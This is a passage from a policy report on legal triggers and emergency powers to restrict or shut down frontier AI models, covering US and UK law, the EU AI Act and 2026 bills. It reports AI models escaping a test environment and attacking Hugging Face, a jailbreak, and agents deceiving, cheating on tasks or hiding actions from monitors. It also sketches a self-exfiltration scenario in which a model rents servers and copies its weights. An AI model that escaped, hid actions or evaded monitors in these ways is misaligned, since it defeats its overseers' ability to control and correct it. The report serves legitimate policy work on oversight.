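The decision is good evidence that a company will sometimes give up a planned product because of its own test results. It is weaker evidence that companies keep advance commitments, because OpenAI did not name a published threshold that the model had failed. A company that sets its standard privately can raise it, as OpenAI may have done here, or lower it without anyone noticing. OpenAI's sacrifice was also limited, because GPT-6 Astra was already on sale and a successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, came out in November. Jackson credits OpenAI for the decision but argues that a private company should not be the one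 to make it.

### What separates the kept commitments from the broken ones

| Commitment | Who judged whether the trigger was met | What followed without a new political or management decision | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Medicare funding warning | Medicare's trustees | A warning | Ignored |
| Deficit limits | White House budget office, from 1987 | Spending cuts | Sometimes applied, then replaced |
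| Prompt corrective action | Bank regulators, from reported capital | Restrictions, and usually closure | Mostly kept, often too late |
| Pandemic bonds | Outside modelling firm | Payment | Kept, but late |
| Bangladesh flood aid | Agreed forecasts | Payment | Kept in time |
| OpenAI's Critical rule | OpenAI | Nothing | Partly kept |

Automatic funding made the clearest difference to whether commitments were kept. In both aid schemes, someone had set aside the funds and agreed on the recipients beforehand, so stopping the payment would have taken more effort than making it. But these promises were also the easiest to keep, because few people oppose sending $5.2 million to flood victims. Halting a leading AI model would upset its developer, its customers and possibly the government that relies on it. The six cases differ too much to separate the effect of the schemes' design from the effect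 of low stakes.

An outside judge helps if the party that made the promise cannot overrule that judge. The Medicare trustees could issue warnings but had no power over Congress. Bank regulators are in a stronger position because the banks they supervise can't repeal the law. OpenAI's safety group makes recommendations that the company's leaders can reject. In November the company announced in *Our first phase of embedded assessments* that it would bring in assessors from Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce. They can examine its models and safeguards from the inside, which should make a broken promise easier to detect, but this access does not by itself let them stop a release.

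There must also be consequences for failing to act. In *The promises and perils of voluntary commitments for AI safety*, Wildeford argues that companies may face none for abandoning voluntary commitments, citing Google's decision in 2025 to drop a pledge not to build AI for weapons. Wildeford adds that negligence law could make voluntary promises more binding. Courts often judge negligence by comparing a company with others in its industry, so a developer could be liable for omitting a safeguard that most others have adopted.

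California has gone further with SB 53, which requires large developers to follow the safety frameworks they publish and lets the state's attorney general seek fines of up to $1 million per violation. In September a watchdog group, the Midas Project, alleged that OpenAI might have broken the law by releasing models without risk assessments it had committed to publish, including one on loss of control (Forlini, 2026, *OpenAI may have violated California's AI safety law with latest model releases*). A $1 million fine is small for a company of OpenAI's size. The law also gives developers a reason to promise less, since a vague framework is harder to violate. Mengesha expects companies to resist precise triggers anyway, because ambiguity gives them more room to bargain with regulators and respond to competitors.

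A trigger that nobody can dispute is useful, but it may be met too late. Deaths in a second country and a bank's recorded capital are hard to dispute because much of the damage has already happened. The Bangladesh scheme avoided this problem by using two forecasts. The earlier, less certain one gave agencies money to prepare, and the later one confirmed that they should go ahead. Governments could likewise fund further AI testing and prepare an order after an early test result, but require stronger evidence before restricting the model.

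OpenAI's 30-minute rule makes a pause the default while evidence is disputed. A government could do the same over a longer period. For example, a temporary limit on a model could begin automatically after three days unless the testing institute had shown the warning to be false. Officials who wanted to avoid the limit would then have to produce evidence, because it would take effect if they failed to decide.

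## Can a legislature pass a law that waits for a trigger?

A limit that takes effect unless officials disprove the warning requires a law that the legislature passes before the warning comes. Legislatures have passed conditional laws, which American lawyers call contingent legislation, for over two centuries. The condition can either start or end a law's duties or powers.

The main forms differ most in what happens when officials do nothing.

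| Form | Example | If officials do nothing |
|---|---|---|
| A duty that starts when a fact is found | Extra duties in the EU AI Act for models trained with a great deal of computation | The duty starts anyway, if the developer can check the fact itself |
| A dormant power that an official can switch on | Britain's Easter Act 1928, which would fix the date of Easter | Nothing changes |
| A ban that ends on a condition | A 2024 US law banning TikTok unless its Chinese owner sold it | The ban continues |
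| A law that expires unless renewed | Britain's armed forces legislation, which Parliament renews every year | The law lapses |

Doing nothing is often the easiest choice for an official, so a legislature that wants a quick response should prefer a law whose measures start without a further decision.

### The American cases

The US Constitution gives all federal legislative power to Congress. People who lost money under conditional laws have therefore argued that Congress gives some of this power away when it lets the president decide whether a law takes effect.

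The Supreme Court first rejected the argument in 1813, in a case about the cargo of a ship, the Brig Aurora. Britain and France, then at war, were both interfering with American trade. Congress had let its restrictions on trade with them lapse, but provided that if only one country stopped interfering, the restrictions would return against the other. President Madison proclaimed in November 1810 that France had stopped. The restrictions on British trade returned three months later, and the government seized the Aurora's cargo, which came from Liverpool. The Court saw no reason why Congress could not revive a law "either expressly or conditionally", according to Justia's *Delegation of Legislative Power*.

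Madison's finding was at best premature, because he relied on a letter from Napoleon's foreign minister and the French went on seizing American ships. The Court answered briefly and did not consider whether the finding was true. An AI developer could mislead an official in a similar way, which is a good reason for a law to require a test and not just the developer's assurance.

In Field v. Clark (1892), importers challenged a tariff law that let in sugar, coffee and some other goods free of duty. The president had to suspend this exemption for any country whose own duties on American products he considered "unequal and unjust". The Court upheld the law partly because Congress had already fixed the duties that would apply during a suspension. It reasoned that the president decided only how long a suspension lasted. This somewhat understated his role, since whether a duty is unjust is not simply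 a question of fact. Constituting America's *Field v. Clark (1892)* notes that scholars dispute whether finding such facts amounts to making law, and compares the president to a police officer who finds that a driver has broken the speed limit.

The Supreme Court required less of Congress in J.W. Hampton v. United States (1928). A 1922 law let the president raise or lower tariffs to match differences in production costs between the United States and competing countries, so Congress had not set the final rates. The Court upheld the law and said that Congress may delegate power if it gives the official an "intelligible principle" to follow.

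The Court has found in only two cases, both in 1935, that Congress gave a public body too much discretion. One of them, Panama Refining, concerned a power to ban interstate shipments of oil produced above state quotas. Justia explains that the law gave the president no guidance on when to use the power and required no finding first. A well-written trigger includes both that guidance and a required finding.

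### How the present Court might treat an AI trigger

Suppose Congress required developers to restrict any model if the Commerce Secretary found that it had broken into a test network in at least five of ten attempts. The law would be much like the one in Field, because Congress would have chosen both the triggering fact and its consequence. A law that let the Secretary take "appropriate measures" against "dangerous" models would be easier to challenge in court. It might still survive, since the Court has accepted standards as loose as "the public interest".

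The current Supreme Court still accepts this approach. In FCC v. Consumers' Research (2025), it upheld a scheme under which telephone companies pay to subsidise phone and internet services, though three justices dissented. According to the National Constitution Center, the Court still says that only Congress has legislative power, but it allows a lot of delegation when the law contains an intelligible principle. The Court also allowed a private company to help run the scheme because the government agency kept the final say. An AI law could similarly let an outside laboratory run the test, but a public official should make the finding.

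The major questions doctrine is a separate obstacle. Courts expect Congress to speak clearly when it gives officials power over matters of great economic or political importance. In February 2026 the Supreme Court ruled 6–3 in Learning Resources v. Trump that an emergency law allowing the president to "regulate" imports did not allow tariffs. Chief Justice Roberts wrote that there is "no exception to the major questions doctrine for emergency statutes" (Reason, 2026). But only three of the six justices in the majority supported that part of the opinion, according to the law firm Venable (2026). The other three reached the same result by an ordinary reading of the text.

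Commentators disagree about what the ruling means for the major questions doctrine. The Regulatory Review's *The Tariff Case and the Major Questions Doctrine* (2026) considers the doctrine more tenuous now, while Del Terzo (2026), in *Article I and the Major Questions Doctrine After Learning Resources*, thinks the decision may reshape executive power well beyond trade. Someone drafting an AI trigger does not need to settle this disagreement, because explicit wording would satisfy both groups of justices. The ruling is a greater threat to officials who stretch an old, general power to cover AI. Explicit wording also matters because American courts stopped deferring to agencies' readings of unclear laws in 2024.

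### British laws that never start

British courts cannot strike down an Act of Parliament for delegating too much power. Parliament routinely lets ministers choose when an Act takes effect, so the greater danger in Britain is that they never bring it into force. The Easter Act needs an order approved by both houses to take effect, and nobody has made one in almost a century.

A court can do only a little when a minister doesn't bring a law into force. Parliament passed a compensation scheme for victims of violent crime in 1988, but ministers never started it, and the Home Secretary later introduced a cheaper scheme instead. In 1995 Britain's highest court ruled, by three votes to two, that the Home Secretary had to keep considering whether to start the original scheme and could not replace it with another. The court did not order him to start the original scheme. A British AI law that took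 effect only when a minister chose could therefore go unused during the emergency it was written for.

Executives can also use their discretion to speed up a law. In September 2026, California's governor ordered officials to accelerate a state law on independent oversight of AI companies, according to *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* (Cappelletti, 2026).

### Thresholds already in AI law

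The EU AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses "systemic risk" if its training used more than 10^25 operations. The developer must notify the European Commission within two weeks. The developer must also test the model for serious risks and reduce them, report serious incidents, and protect the model from theft and attack.

Developers can predict when they will cross this threshold. Training takes roughly six operations per weight for each token of text, so a model with 100 billion weights and 15 trillion tokens needs about 9 × 10^24 operations, just under the threshold. Training on two trillion more tokens would put it over. A capability test can't warn developers this early, because it can't be run until there is a model to test.

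| Law or bill | Threshold (operations) | What it starts | Who can change the threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | 10^25 | Risk testing, incident reports and security | The Commission, unless Parliament or the Council objects |
| California's SB 53 | 10^26 | Disclosure and incident reports, with more duties for companies earning over $500 million a year | The legislature, with yearly advice from a state agency |
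| S. 2938, a US Senate bill | 10^26 | Federal testing | The Energy Secretary, if Congress approves |

New York's RAISE Act also uses 10^26. Senator Josh Hawley introduced S. 2938 in September 2025. According to LegisLetter's *S. 2938*, the bill would set up its testing programme within 90 days and fine developers who did not comply at least $1 million a day. CongressDocket, which summarises bills, describes the power to change the bill's definition.

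The European Parliament and the Council normally have three months to object to a new threshold, and either can block it alone. Congress could not give one of its chambers the same veto. In INS v. Chadha (1983), the Supreme Court ruled that Congress can overturn an official's decision only by passing a measure through both chambers and sending it to the president. Hawley's bill prevents unwanted changes by requiring Congress to approve them first, but this would also slow the correction of a bad threshold.

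### The Sanders and Casar bill

On 23 September 2026, Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced a bill that would permanently ban superintelligence and temporarily pause work on other advanced AI. The pause would begin immediately and cover systems trained with 10^25 operations or more, according to *Sanders superintelligence ban would pause AI and jail violators* (Stan, 2026). OpenAI's GPT-4, released in 2023, probably exceeded that threshold. Violators could face up to 20 years in prison.

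The pause would end when a new Department of Artificial Intelligence was fully staffed and had set clear rules. Companies would then need a charter from the department to build or sell advanced AI. *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, the summary by sponsors Sanders and Casar, also lists a process for reviewing models as a condition for ending the pause.

Lifting the pause would not require another vote, but these conditions leave its length very uncertain. A president could shorten it by hiring quickly and issuing thin rules, or prolong it by leaving posts empty. Congress could also prolong it by withholding money. If the rules took 2.4 years, the average that Public Citizen found for rules with large economic effects, the pause would outlast the Congress that passed it.

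The permanent ban also has triggers. It would apply to systems that "match or exceed" human abilities across a broad range of tasks, which some people would argue already describes models on sale. Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026) reports that the bill also bans systems with "superintelligence precursor characteristics", such as the capacity to deceive humans, change their own functions or help design weapons of mass destruction. Models have already deceived people in tests, so the ban's scope would depend heavily on how regulators defined deception.

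Cappelletti reported that some AI company employees supported the bill but that it was unlikely to pass Congress. Its sponsors would have to reintroduce it in January.

Sanders had earlier proposed a ban that would be harder to end. The *Artificial Intelligence Data Center Moratorium Act* (2026), a U.S. Senate bill, would stop the construction of AI data centres until Congress passed laws meeting a long list of conditions. These include federal approval of AI products, protection against job losses and no increase in consumers' electricity bills. At least one of the laws would have to end the moratorium explicitly. Congress can repeal its own laws at any time, so the list would not bind a later majority. In practice, the bill is an ordinary ban with a statement of what its sponsor wants in return for lifting it.

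### Objections to writing the trigger now

A trigger written today may measure the wrong thing, as thresholds on training computation already do in part. The EU deals with this by treating its threshold as a presumption. A developer can argue that its model is an exception, and the Commission can designate a model below the threshold as a systemic risk on other grounds, such as how many people use it. This helps, but it leads to more argument about individual models. A legislature could also use computation only to choose which models to test, and base any further action on the test results.

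Lawsuits are another worry, since a developer facing a costly restriction will look for a judge who will suspend it. Congress handled this fairly well in the TikTok law, which sent challenges to a single appeals court and gave companies 165 days to file them. The Supreme Court upheld the law on 17 January 2025, two days before the ban took effect, although the new president then told officials not to enforce it. TikTok could sue early because the law named the company and set a deadline. An AI law could also allow an early challenge if it imposed some duty from the start, such as giving testers access to models, but a dispute over whether a particular model had met the trigger would still have to wait.

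The complaint that conditional laws let legislators avoid deciding is harder to answer. A legislator can take credit for being tough by voting for a strict trigger that they believe will never be met. But a law that fixes the consequence in advance, as the US tariff law of 1890 did, settles the most contentious question. The complaint is much stronger against a law that lets an official choose both when to act and what to do. Frazier (2026), in *Who, If Anyone, Should Have a License to Kill AI?*, finds this kind of vagueness in current proposals for AI shutdown powers.

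### A model clause

The following clause turns the earlier example of the simulated company network into law.

> (1) A developer must give the Institute access, within seven days of a request, to any model whose training used more than 10^26 operations or that the Director names in writing. (2) If the Director finds that such a model, with its safeguards switched off, broke into the test network without human help in at least five of ten attempts, the Director must publish the finding within three working days. (3) Starting 48 hours after publication, the developer must restrict the model to security teams on the Institute's list. (4) The restriction ends after 60 days unless the Director publishes a new finding from a new test. (5) The Director may change the test or the number of successes required by regulation, but only to identify models that would make serious attacks much easier, and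 not for a model already under test. (6) A developer may challenge a finding in the court of appeals within ten days. The court must decide within 30 days, and the restriction stays in force until it does.

| Phrase | What it does |
|---|---|
| "within seven days of a request" | Creates a duty before any emergency, so developers can challenge the law early |
| "or that the Director names" | Covers a dangerous model below the computation threshold |
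| "If the Director finds" | Makes a public official responsible for the finding |
| "at least five of ten attempts" | Gives a court a definite fact to check |
| "must publish" | Stops the Director from sitting on a bad result |
| "Starting 48 hours after publication" | Starts the restriction without another order |
| "ends after 60 days unless" | Lifts the restriction if officials do nothing |
| "only to identify models that" | Supplies the intelligible principle that Hampton requires |
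| "stays in force until it does" | Keeps a lawsuit from delaying the response, though judges may resist this limit on their powers |

The clause has a serious flaw because it doesn't account for a model's safeguards. Claude Fable 5 would probably have broken into the test network often enough to meet the trigger with its safeguards off, so the clause would have kept it from the public no matter how well those safeguards worked. A legislature could exempt models whose safeguards the Institute had tested, but it would have to decide how many successful jailbreaks to allow.

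## Who could order an AI system stopped, and under what law?

The model clause for the simulated company network would give officials a power designed for AI. American and British officials who wanted to stop an AI model in December 2026 would have to rely on laws about exports, war and other emergencies. The European Union's AI Act allows it to tell a developer to restrict or recall a general-purpose model, but has no fast procedure for doing so. Members of Congress and one AI company have proposed new powers, but none had become law by 5 December.

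### Powers that already exist

| Law | Who decides | What they must find | What they can order | How fast |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| US export controls | Commerce Department | Foreigners' access threatens national security or foreign policy | A licence requirement for that access | Hours |
| International Emergency Economic Powers Act (IEEPA) | President | An "unusual and extraordinary threat" that comes largely from abroad | A ban on dealings in which a foreigner has an interest | Hours |
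| Defense Production Act | President | The measure promotes national defence | Priority for government orders, control of scarce supplies | Probably days or weeks |
| Communications Act, section 706 | President | War or a threat of war | Closure of wired communications facilities | Hours |
| EU AI Act, Article 93 | European Commission | The measure is "necessary and appropriate" | Restriction, withdrawal or recall of a model | Probably weeks or months |
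| UK Civil Contingencies Act | Ministers | A serious emergency that existing laws may not be able to handle | Almost anything an Act of Parliament could do | Hours |

The speeds are mostly estimates, because export controls are the only one of these powers that a government has used to take a frontier model offline. The Commerce Department can tell a single company that a particular product needs a licence, without writing a general rule first. In 2018 Congress exempted export controls from most of the usual requirements for public comment and court review, so a company can argue little in court except that an order is unconstitutional or goes beyond what the law allows.

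The Fable 5 order affected businesses other than Anthropic. Greenberg Traurig warned that a company might break the rules if a foreign employee used an internal tool that passed requests to the model. Some tools switch to the newest model automatically, so the company might not know it was using Fable 5.

But export controls restrict only foreigners, so a developer that could check its users' nationality, which Anthropic could not do in June, could keep serving Americans. Its American staff could also keep training and using the model inside the company, which makes export controls a poor response to a model that might escape its developer's control. The controls also may not legally cover online access, because the department's older guidance generally did not treat using software over the internet as an export.

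President Trump tried to use the International Emergency Economic Powers Act (IEEPA) against TikTok in 2020. Two federal courts blocked the measures, partly because the Act does not let the president restrict the exchange of informational materials. A developer could make a similar argument about a chatbot, whose output is mostly text. IEEPA is better suited to foreign models. In 2024 the Commerce Department used powers based on the Act to ban sales of antivirus software from Kaspersky, a Russian company. To stop an American company from using its own model internally, officials would have to find some foreign interest in the model.

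The Defense Production Act lets the president put the government's orders ahead of other customers' and direct scarce supplies to national defence. The government might try to stretch the Act to redirect a developer's computing power, which would stop an internal model as well as a public one. But after the February ruling on tariffs, courts would probably want clearer wording in the statute. The Act has been more useful for gathering information. President Biden used it in October 2023 to order developers to report on their largest training runs, and President Trump cancelled that order in January 2025.

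Section 706 of the Communications Act, which Congress extended to wires in January 1942, presumably lets the president close the cables that carry internet traffic, but only after proclaiming a war or a threat of war. Closing them would cut off everyone who relied on them, and a model inside a data centre could still keep running. A president might argue that the data centre is itself a communications facility, but no court has tested that reading.

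Article 93 of the EU AI Act contains the only power in the table that a legislature wrote for AI. It lets the European Commission "request" that a developer restrict, withdraw or recall a general-purpose model. If the developer refuses, the Commission can fine it up to 3 percent of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Before making a request, the Commission may hold a "structured dialogue" with the developer, and it would probably want to evaluate the model too. The Act mostly exempts research and development before a model reaches the market. Its preamble also exempts models that a company uses only internally, if they are not essential to a product or service and do not affect people's rights.

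Britain's Civil Contingencies Act 2004 is the broadest of the six. Ministers can make emergency regulations if there is an urgent threat of serious damage to human welfare or the environment, or of war or terrorism seriously damaging security. The regulations could cover a model that a company in Britain used only internally. They lapse after seven days unless both houses of Parliament approve them, and after thirty days in any case, although ministers can make new ones. The government did not use this power even for COVID-19. A worrying test result would probably not be enough, because the Act requires an emergency that has happened, is happening or is about to happen.

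None of the four American laws would clearly have let officials stop the unreleased prototype that took part in the attack on Hugging Face.

### Bills and drafts from 2026

| Proposal | Who could stop a model | Required finding | Stage reached |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Kill Switch Act | Secretary of Homeland Security | One of four kinds of incident has happened | Introduced on 23 July |
| FRONTIER Act | Secretary of Commerce | Imminent risk of at least 50 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion in damage | Introduced in the House |
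| Senate draft | Federal government | The model is unsafe | Talks stalled by 29 September |
| Anthropic's draft | Federal judge | Imminent risk of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage | With lawmakers by 16 October |
| SAFE AI Act | Federal government | "Serious and immediate danger" | Outline published on 19 November |

The announcement of Lieu and Moran's bill, Office of Rep. Ted Lieu's *Reps Lieu and Moran Introduce Bill to Require Kill Switch* (2026), describes a power over systems that "can cause catastrophic harm". The text is narrower, because the Secretary of Homeland Security could act only after something had gone wrong. The U.S. House of Representatives' *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026) lists four kinds of incident:

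- a model interferes with a lawful instruction to shut it down;
- behaviour that its developer or operator did not intend kills at least ten people or does $100 million in damage;
- a model hides an ability, intention or action from a monitoring or shutdown system;
- a model pursues a goal that its developer or operator did not intend.

The Secretary could then order any proportionate action, including a complete shutdown. The company would have to preserve the model's weights and operating data, and officials would check that it had obeyed. Fines for disobeying could reach $20 million a day. The bill covers companies that earn at least $500 million a year from such models, an amount equal to 25 days of maximum fines.

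The bill would also require companies to maintain the technical ability to stop their models. According to Roll Call, Brendan Steinhauser of the Alliance for Secure AI, which supports the bill, said no existing law guarantees that companies have this ability.

Trahan and Obernolte's FRONTIER Act would let the Secretary of Commerce issue orders before any harm occurred, and it covers a model's development and internal use as well as its release. According to the Office of Rep. Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026), the risk must involve one of three things: help with a cyberweapon or a weapon of mass destruction, a cyberattack or serious crime that the model carries out without meaningful human oversight, or a model that evades human control. On preliminary evidence, the Secretary could issue an order lasting up to 45 days. With a full written finding, the Secretary could issue a 90-day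 order, renewable only with a new finding.

Some of the warnings would come from outside the government. Under the U.S. House of Representatives' *The FRONTIER Act* (2026), the largest developers would have to hire a licensed evaluator, which would have 72 hours to tell the Secretary about any imminent catastrophic risk it found. The commentary *Congress moves at tech pace* describes the bill as mainly a way to let the government see what developers are doing, but with "a big stick".

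Anthropic's draft has almost the same harm threshold and the same 72-hour rule, but a court would decide whether to suspend a model. According to The News International's *What Anthropic's draft AI bill would let Washington block?* (2026), the Commerce Department would have to ask a federal judge in Washington for the suspension, and no other agency or official could do so. After the Fable 5 order, Anthropic has an obvious interest in requiring a judge's approval.

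The Senate draft was less definite. It would reportedly let the government block a release and let the developer challenge the decision in federal court (Stan, 2026, *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*). In mid-September, negotiators were still discussing how much power the government should have and who would run the safety tests. In the announcement from the Office of Congresswoman Sara Jacobs, the sponsors of the SAFE AI Act promise "targeted emergency authority" and say the bill would let states adopt stronger protections.

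California's SB 1047, a narrower measure, would have required developers of the largest models to be able to shut them down completely, but Governor Newsom vetoed it. SB 53 has no such requirement. The FRONTIER Act would stop states from adding their own rules on transparency, auditing and incident reporting. Its summary doesn't list shutdown powers among the rules it would block, so a state might still be able to create such powers.

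### How the proposals would have applied in 2026

The AI Kill Switch Act might not have covered the attack on Hugging Face. Its text is dated 13 July, eight days before OpenAI admitted responsibility. It excludes anything that happens during structured testing, and OpenAI was testing its models' hacking ability when they escaped. Officials could argue that this exception stopped applying once the models left the controlled environment. But the bill also appears to cover only models that a company offers to others, and one of the models was an unreleased prototype.

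The FRONTIER Act covers internal use, so the prototype's status would not have mattered. The harm threshold of fifty deaths or $1 billion in damage would have been harder to meet, because the models had only stolen the answers to a test. The Secretary could have argued that the next escape might be much worse, but would have had to show that the danger was imminent.

The same threshold might have prevented the Fable 5 order, since the jailbreak seems to have given attackers little new help. Under the FRONTIER Act, Anthropic could have demanded a quick hearing at which the Secretary would have had to justify the order. The bill would also make its procedure the only way for federal officials to restrict a frontier model because of an imminent catastrophic risk. But officials might avoid it by claiming a different reason, such as keeping a useful technology away from foreign rivals.

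These proposals are meant for emergencies, but an early warning usually isn't an emergency. An AI system that breaks into a test network in five of ten attempts has shown a dangerous ability without posing an imminent threat to fifty people. The model clause would let officials restrict the system at that stage. Under the AI Kill Switch Act, they would probably have to wait for an incident, and under the FRONTIER Act, for an imminent risk.

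### Britain's disagreement over a shutdown power

In late summer 2026, members of both houses of Parliament proposed giving Britain a legal way to switch off an AI model in an emergency. The government rejected the idea in September. The Cabinet Office, which leads on AI safety, said that the UK "cannot simply turn AI off" and that blocking a model in Britain would not stop people elsewhere from developing or misusing it. Slashdot's *UK Government Rejects 'Kill Switch' Idea For Dangerous AI* (2026) quotes this response from a BBC report, along with former OpenAI employee Daniel Kokotajlo, who said an emergency switch-off would do little to protect people from superintelligence built in the United States.

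A month later, the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee, a cross-party group of MPs, began an inquiry into AI safety by hearing from former employees of OpenAI and Anthropic. Its chair, Liam Byrne, said AI companies must not have the freedom to "unleash dangers they cannot control" (*House of Commons Committee opens major new inquiry into AI security risks*, 2026).

The Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee's report *Guardrails for growth* (2026) lists the lack of powers to restrict or halt deployment as one of ten critical gaps in Britain's framework for AI safety. The AI Security Institute, the government's testing body, depends on developers' voluntary cooperation. The committee points out that this does not guarantee action when the institute and a company disagree about whether a model is safe. It thinks the government, which is accountable to Parliament, should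 decide which risks society accepts.

The two sides agree more than their conclusions suggest. The committee accepts that American and Chinese companies outside Britain's jurisdiction develop most of the best models, and it wants an international convention as well as new British laws.

The government's argument shows that a British shutdown power would not be enough, but the power could still protect British hospitals or banks from a model malfunctioning in their systems. Britain also has more reach than the government implies, because Google DeepMind is headquartered in London, though its parent company is American. The argument is much stronger against using the power to prevent superintelligence, since one country's ban would leave developers elsewhere free to continue.

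In an extreme emergency, ministers could probably already use the Civil Contingencies Act to order British data centres to stop running a model and network operators to block it. So the committee's proposal would matter most in less extreme cases, such as a dispute over a test result before release.

### Objections and proposed safeguards

In their article, Frazier and Lisa Klaassen mainly complain that lawmakers have left it dangerously unclear who would decide on a shutdown, what they could shut off and when they would be justified. The AI Kill Switch Act names the decision-maker, but two of its four triggers are very broad. A programming agent that deleted a log file to hide a mistake might count as having concealed an action from a monitoring system, and an agent that cheated on a task might count as having pursued a goal nobody intended. Incidents like these are common enough that a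 Secretary who wanted to act against a company could often find one. The requirement that any action be proportionate should protect the company from a complete shutdown over a deleted log, but a court would have to decide what "proportionate" means.

The FRONTIER Act and Anthropic's draft use numbers, which look more precise. Counting deaths after a disaster is simple, but nobody can measure how likely a model is to cause fifty deaths next week. A test result, such as five successful break-ins, is easier to check, but experts may disagree about what it means for the real world.

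In *The Emergency Need to Limit Emergency Powers*, a post for the libertarian Cato Institute, Frazier (2026) warns that fear of an AI catastrophe could make emergency powers routine before any emergency has occurred. The use of older emergency powers gives this warning some support. President Carter declared a national emergency over Iran under IEEPA in November 1979, and presidents have renewed it every year for more than four decades. An order under the AI Kill Switch Act would have no end date. The FRONTIER Act handles this better because its orders expire, and the Secretary must lift them sooner if the risk passes.

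Frazier's warning is a stronger argument against using a shutdown power early than against creating one early. If Congress debates the limits of that power before a disaster, it has time to hear from companies and civil liberties groups, whereas afterward it may pass something closer to the PATRIOT Act.

Better definitions would do less to prevent political misuse. The president can dismiss cabinet secretaries at will, and some observers already suspected that hostility to Anthropic motivated the June order. Under the AI Kill Switch Act, a company would have 48 hours to ask the Secretary to reconsider, and the order would stay in force in the meantime. If the Secretary did not answer within five days, the request would fail. The company could also ask a federal appeals court in Washington to review the order. The FRONTIER Act gives companies more protection because it puts the burden of justifying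 the order on the Secretary.

Anthropic's draft goes further by requiring a judge's approval first. Federal judges can issue a temporary restraining order within hours, but they would have to assess technical evidence quickly, and even a day's delay could matter if a model were spreading across the internet. Under American surveillance law, the Attorney General can approve foreign-intelligence surveillance immediately in an emergency, but must apply to a special court within seven days. An AI law could adopt a similar compromise, letting the Secretary stop a model immediately but ending the order after a week unless a judge confirmed it.

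Publishing the evidence for an order would make misuse easier to spot. The FRONTIER Act requires every order to state its basis and the conditions for lifting it, and Congress would receive a copy. The AI Kill Switch Act requires a report to Congress. Neither requirement replaces publication, because most of those who found the government's case weak in June were outside specialists. Officials would have to withhold details that could help attackers, but they could usually publish what a model did in a test and how other models performed on the same task.

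A shutdown also hurts people who did nothing wrong. Greenberg Traurig noted that companies had built Anthropic's models into sales systems, customer services and programming tools, and that the June order could interrupt these even for firms whose users were all American. Older Anthropic models stayed available, so many customers could switch, though they might first have to check that a replacement complied with their contracts and regulations. The AI Kill Switch Act directs officials to consider backup systems, earlier versions of a model and the risk to critical infrastructure, but only when they write the general rules on shutdown capability. For an emergency order, it requires only that the action be proportionate and that the company notify users where practicable.

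No shutdown order can recall weights that a developer has published, that someone has stolen, or that a model has copied to an outside server. The Commons committee expects the problem of published weights to grow, because Chinese developers are releasing more models whose weights anyone can download. A power that covers development and internal use could stop a model before any copies get out, but one limited to products on the market would often come too late.

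## What would a government do in the first hours and days?

A legal power to stop an AI model helps only if officials hear about the danger in time, know which model to stop and can reach the people running it. A contingency plan therefore sets out how the government will detect a problem, who reports it to whom, which agency leads, how officials reach the company and the cloud providers that rent out computing power, what to tell the public, and how to return to normal.

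Many governments have plans for the first hours and days of a flood or cyberattack. According to The Future Society, a nonprofit that works on AI policy, the United States has no federal plan for when an AI system crosses a dangerous capability threshold. China has included AI in its national emergency plan since February 2025, but much of the detail is missing.

### What counts as losing control

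Officials can't activate a plan for loss of control until they agree on what the term means. Bengio and colleagues reserve it for AI systems that operate outside anyone's control when regaining control would be extremely costly or impossible. *Strengthening Emergency Preparedness and Response for AI Loss of Control Incidents* (2025), a study by Somani, Friedman and colleagues for the research organisation RAND, uses a wider definition. It includes any failure of human oversight to constrain an autonomous, general-purpose AI system, if the consequences are unintended and potentially catastrophic. Apollo Research's *The Loss of Control Playbook* (2025) warns that policymakers must act without a shared definition.

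The attack on Hugging Face probably falls outside the narrower definition because OpenAI could deactivate the prototype. But UNECA's *Key risk factors for AI loss of control came together* (2026) reports that a United Nations scientific panel found that the main risk factors for loss of control were present together in that attack.

The choice of definition also affects how many alarms a duty officer receives. In July 2026, the Loss of Control Observatory, funded by Britain's AI Security Institute, logged more than 300 cases of AI systems slipping out of their users' control (The News International, *AI 'loss of control' cases nearly double in a month*, 2026). That is about ten a day, and few if any would meet the narrower definition.

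The observatory relies on what users post on X, so it can't monitor models that companies use only internally. For those models, governments depend on developers' own tests and monitoring, which outsiders rarely check, as Somani and colleagues point out.

### A suspected escape, hour by hour

Suppose that at 6 p.m. on a Friday, a monitoring system at an American AI company raises an alert. A research model that only staff can use seems to have rented servers from a cloud provider and sent those servers a file large enough to hold its weights. The times below are guesses, and the last column reflects published American plans and laws as of December 2026.

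| Time | What needs to happen | Whose job is it? |
|---|---|---|
| Friday, 6 p.m. | Staff pause the model, cancel its passwords and save the logs | The company's |
| 8 p.m. | Someone works out whether the model, a thief or an employee sent the file | The company's, and no agency has to check the answer |
| 10 p.m. | The company tells the federal government | The company's, but the White House was still designing a reporting process in October |
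| Midnight | One agency takes charge | No named owner |
| Saturday, 2 a.m. | The cloud provider freezes the account | The provider's |
| 6 a.m. | Officials ask other providers, at home and abroad, to look for copies | No named owner |
| Noon | Officials warn likely targets, such as hospitals and banks, and then the public | No named owner |
| Sunday | Officials decide whether to order a wider shutdown | Depends on which law they use |
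| The following week | Someone decides that no copies remain and lifts the restrictions | No named owner |

Officials would improvise some of this. The White House's new AI task force, the Super Intelligence Force, would probably want to take charge. A 2016 presidential directive on cyberattacks gave the FBI the lead in investigating attackers and the Department of Homeland Security the lead in helping victims. But the directive was written for attacks by people, so it gives neither agency the job of examining an AI model.

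The government's next steps depend on whether the answer at 8 p.m. is that a thief took the weights or that the model copied itself. The FBI can look for a thief, but if the model copied itself, pausing the original may leave a copy running elsewhere. The company holds nearly all the evidence and has an obvious interest in the more reassuring answer.

Delay is especially dangerous on the first night. Somani and colleagues warn that containment may fail if an AI system gains control of significant resources before anyone detects the problem. The cloud provider can usually freeze the first account under its own contract, without a government order. If the system is also using an account with another provider, that account is harder to find, because no US agency can verify where the most powerful AI chips are or what is running on them, according to The Future Society. The search might also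 have to include innocent customers' accounts, because the system could be using stolen credentials. The models that attacked Hugging Face got in that way, as Ortutay, Huamani and O'Brien (2026) report in *OpenAI says rogue AI models broke free from human control*.

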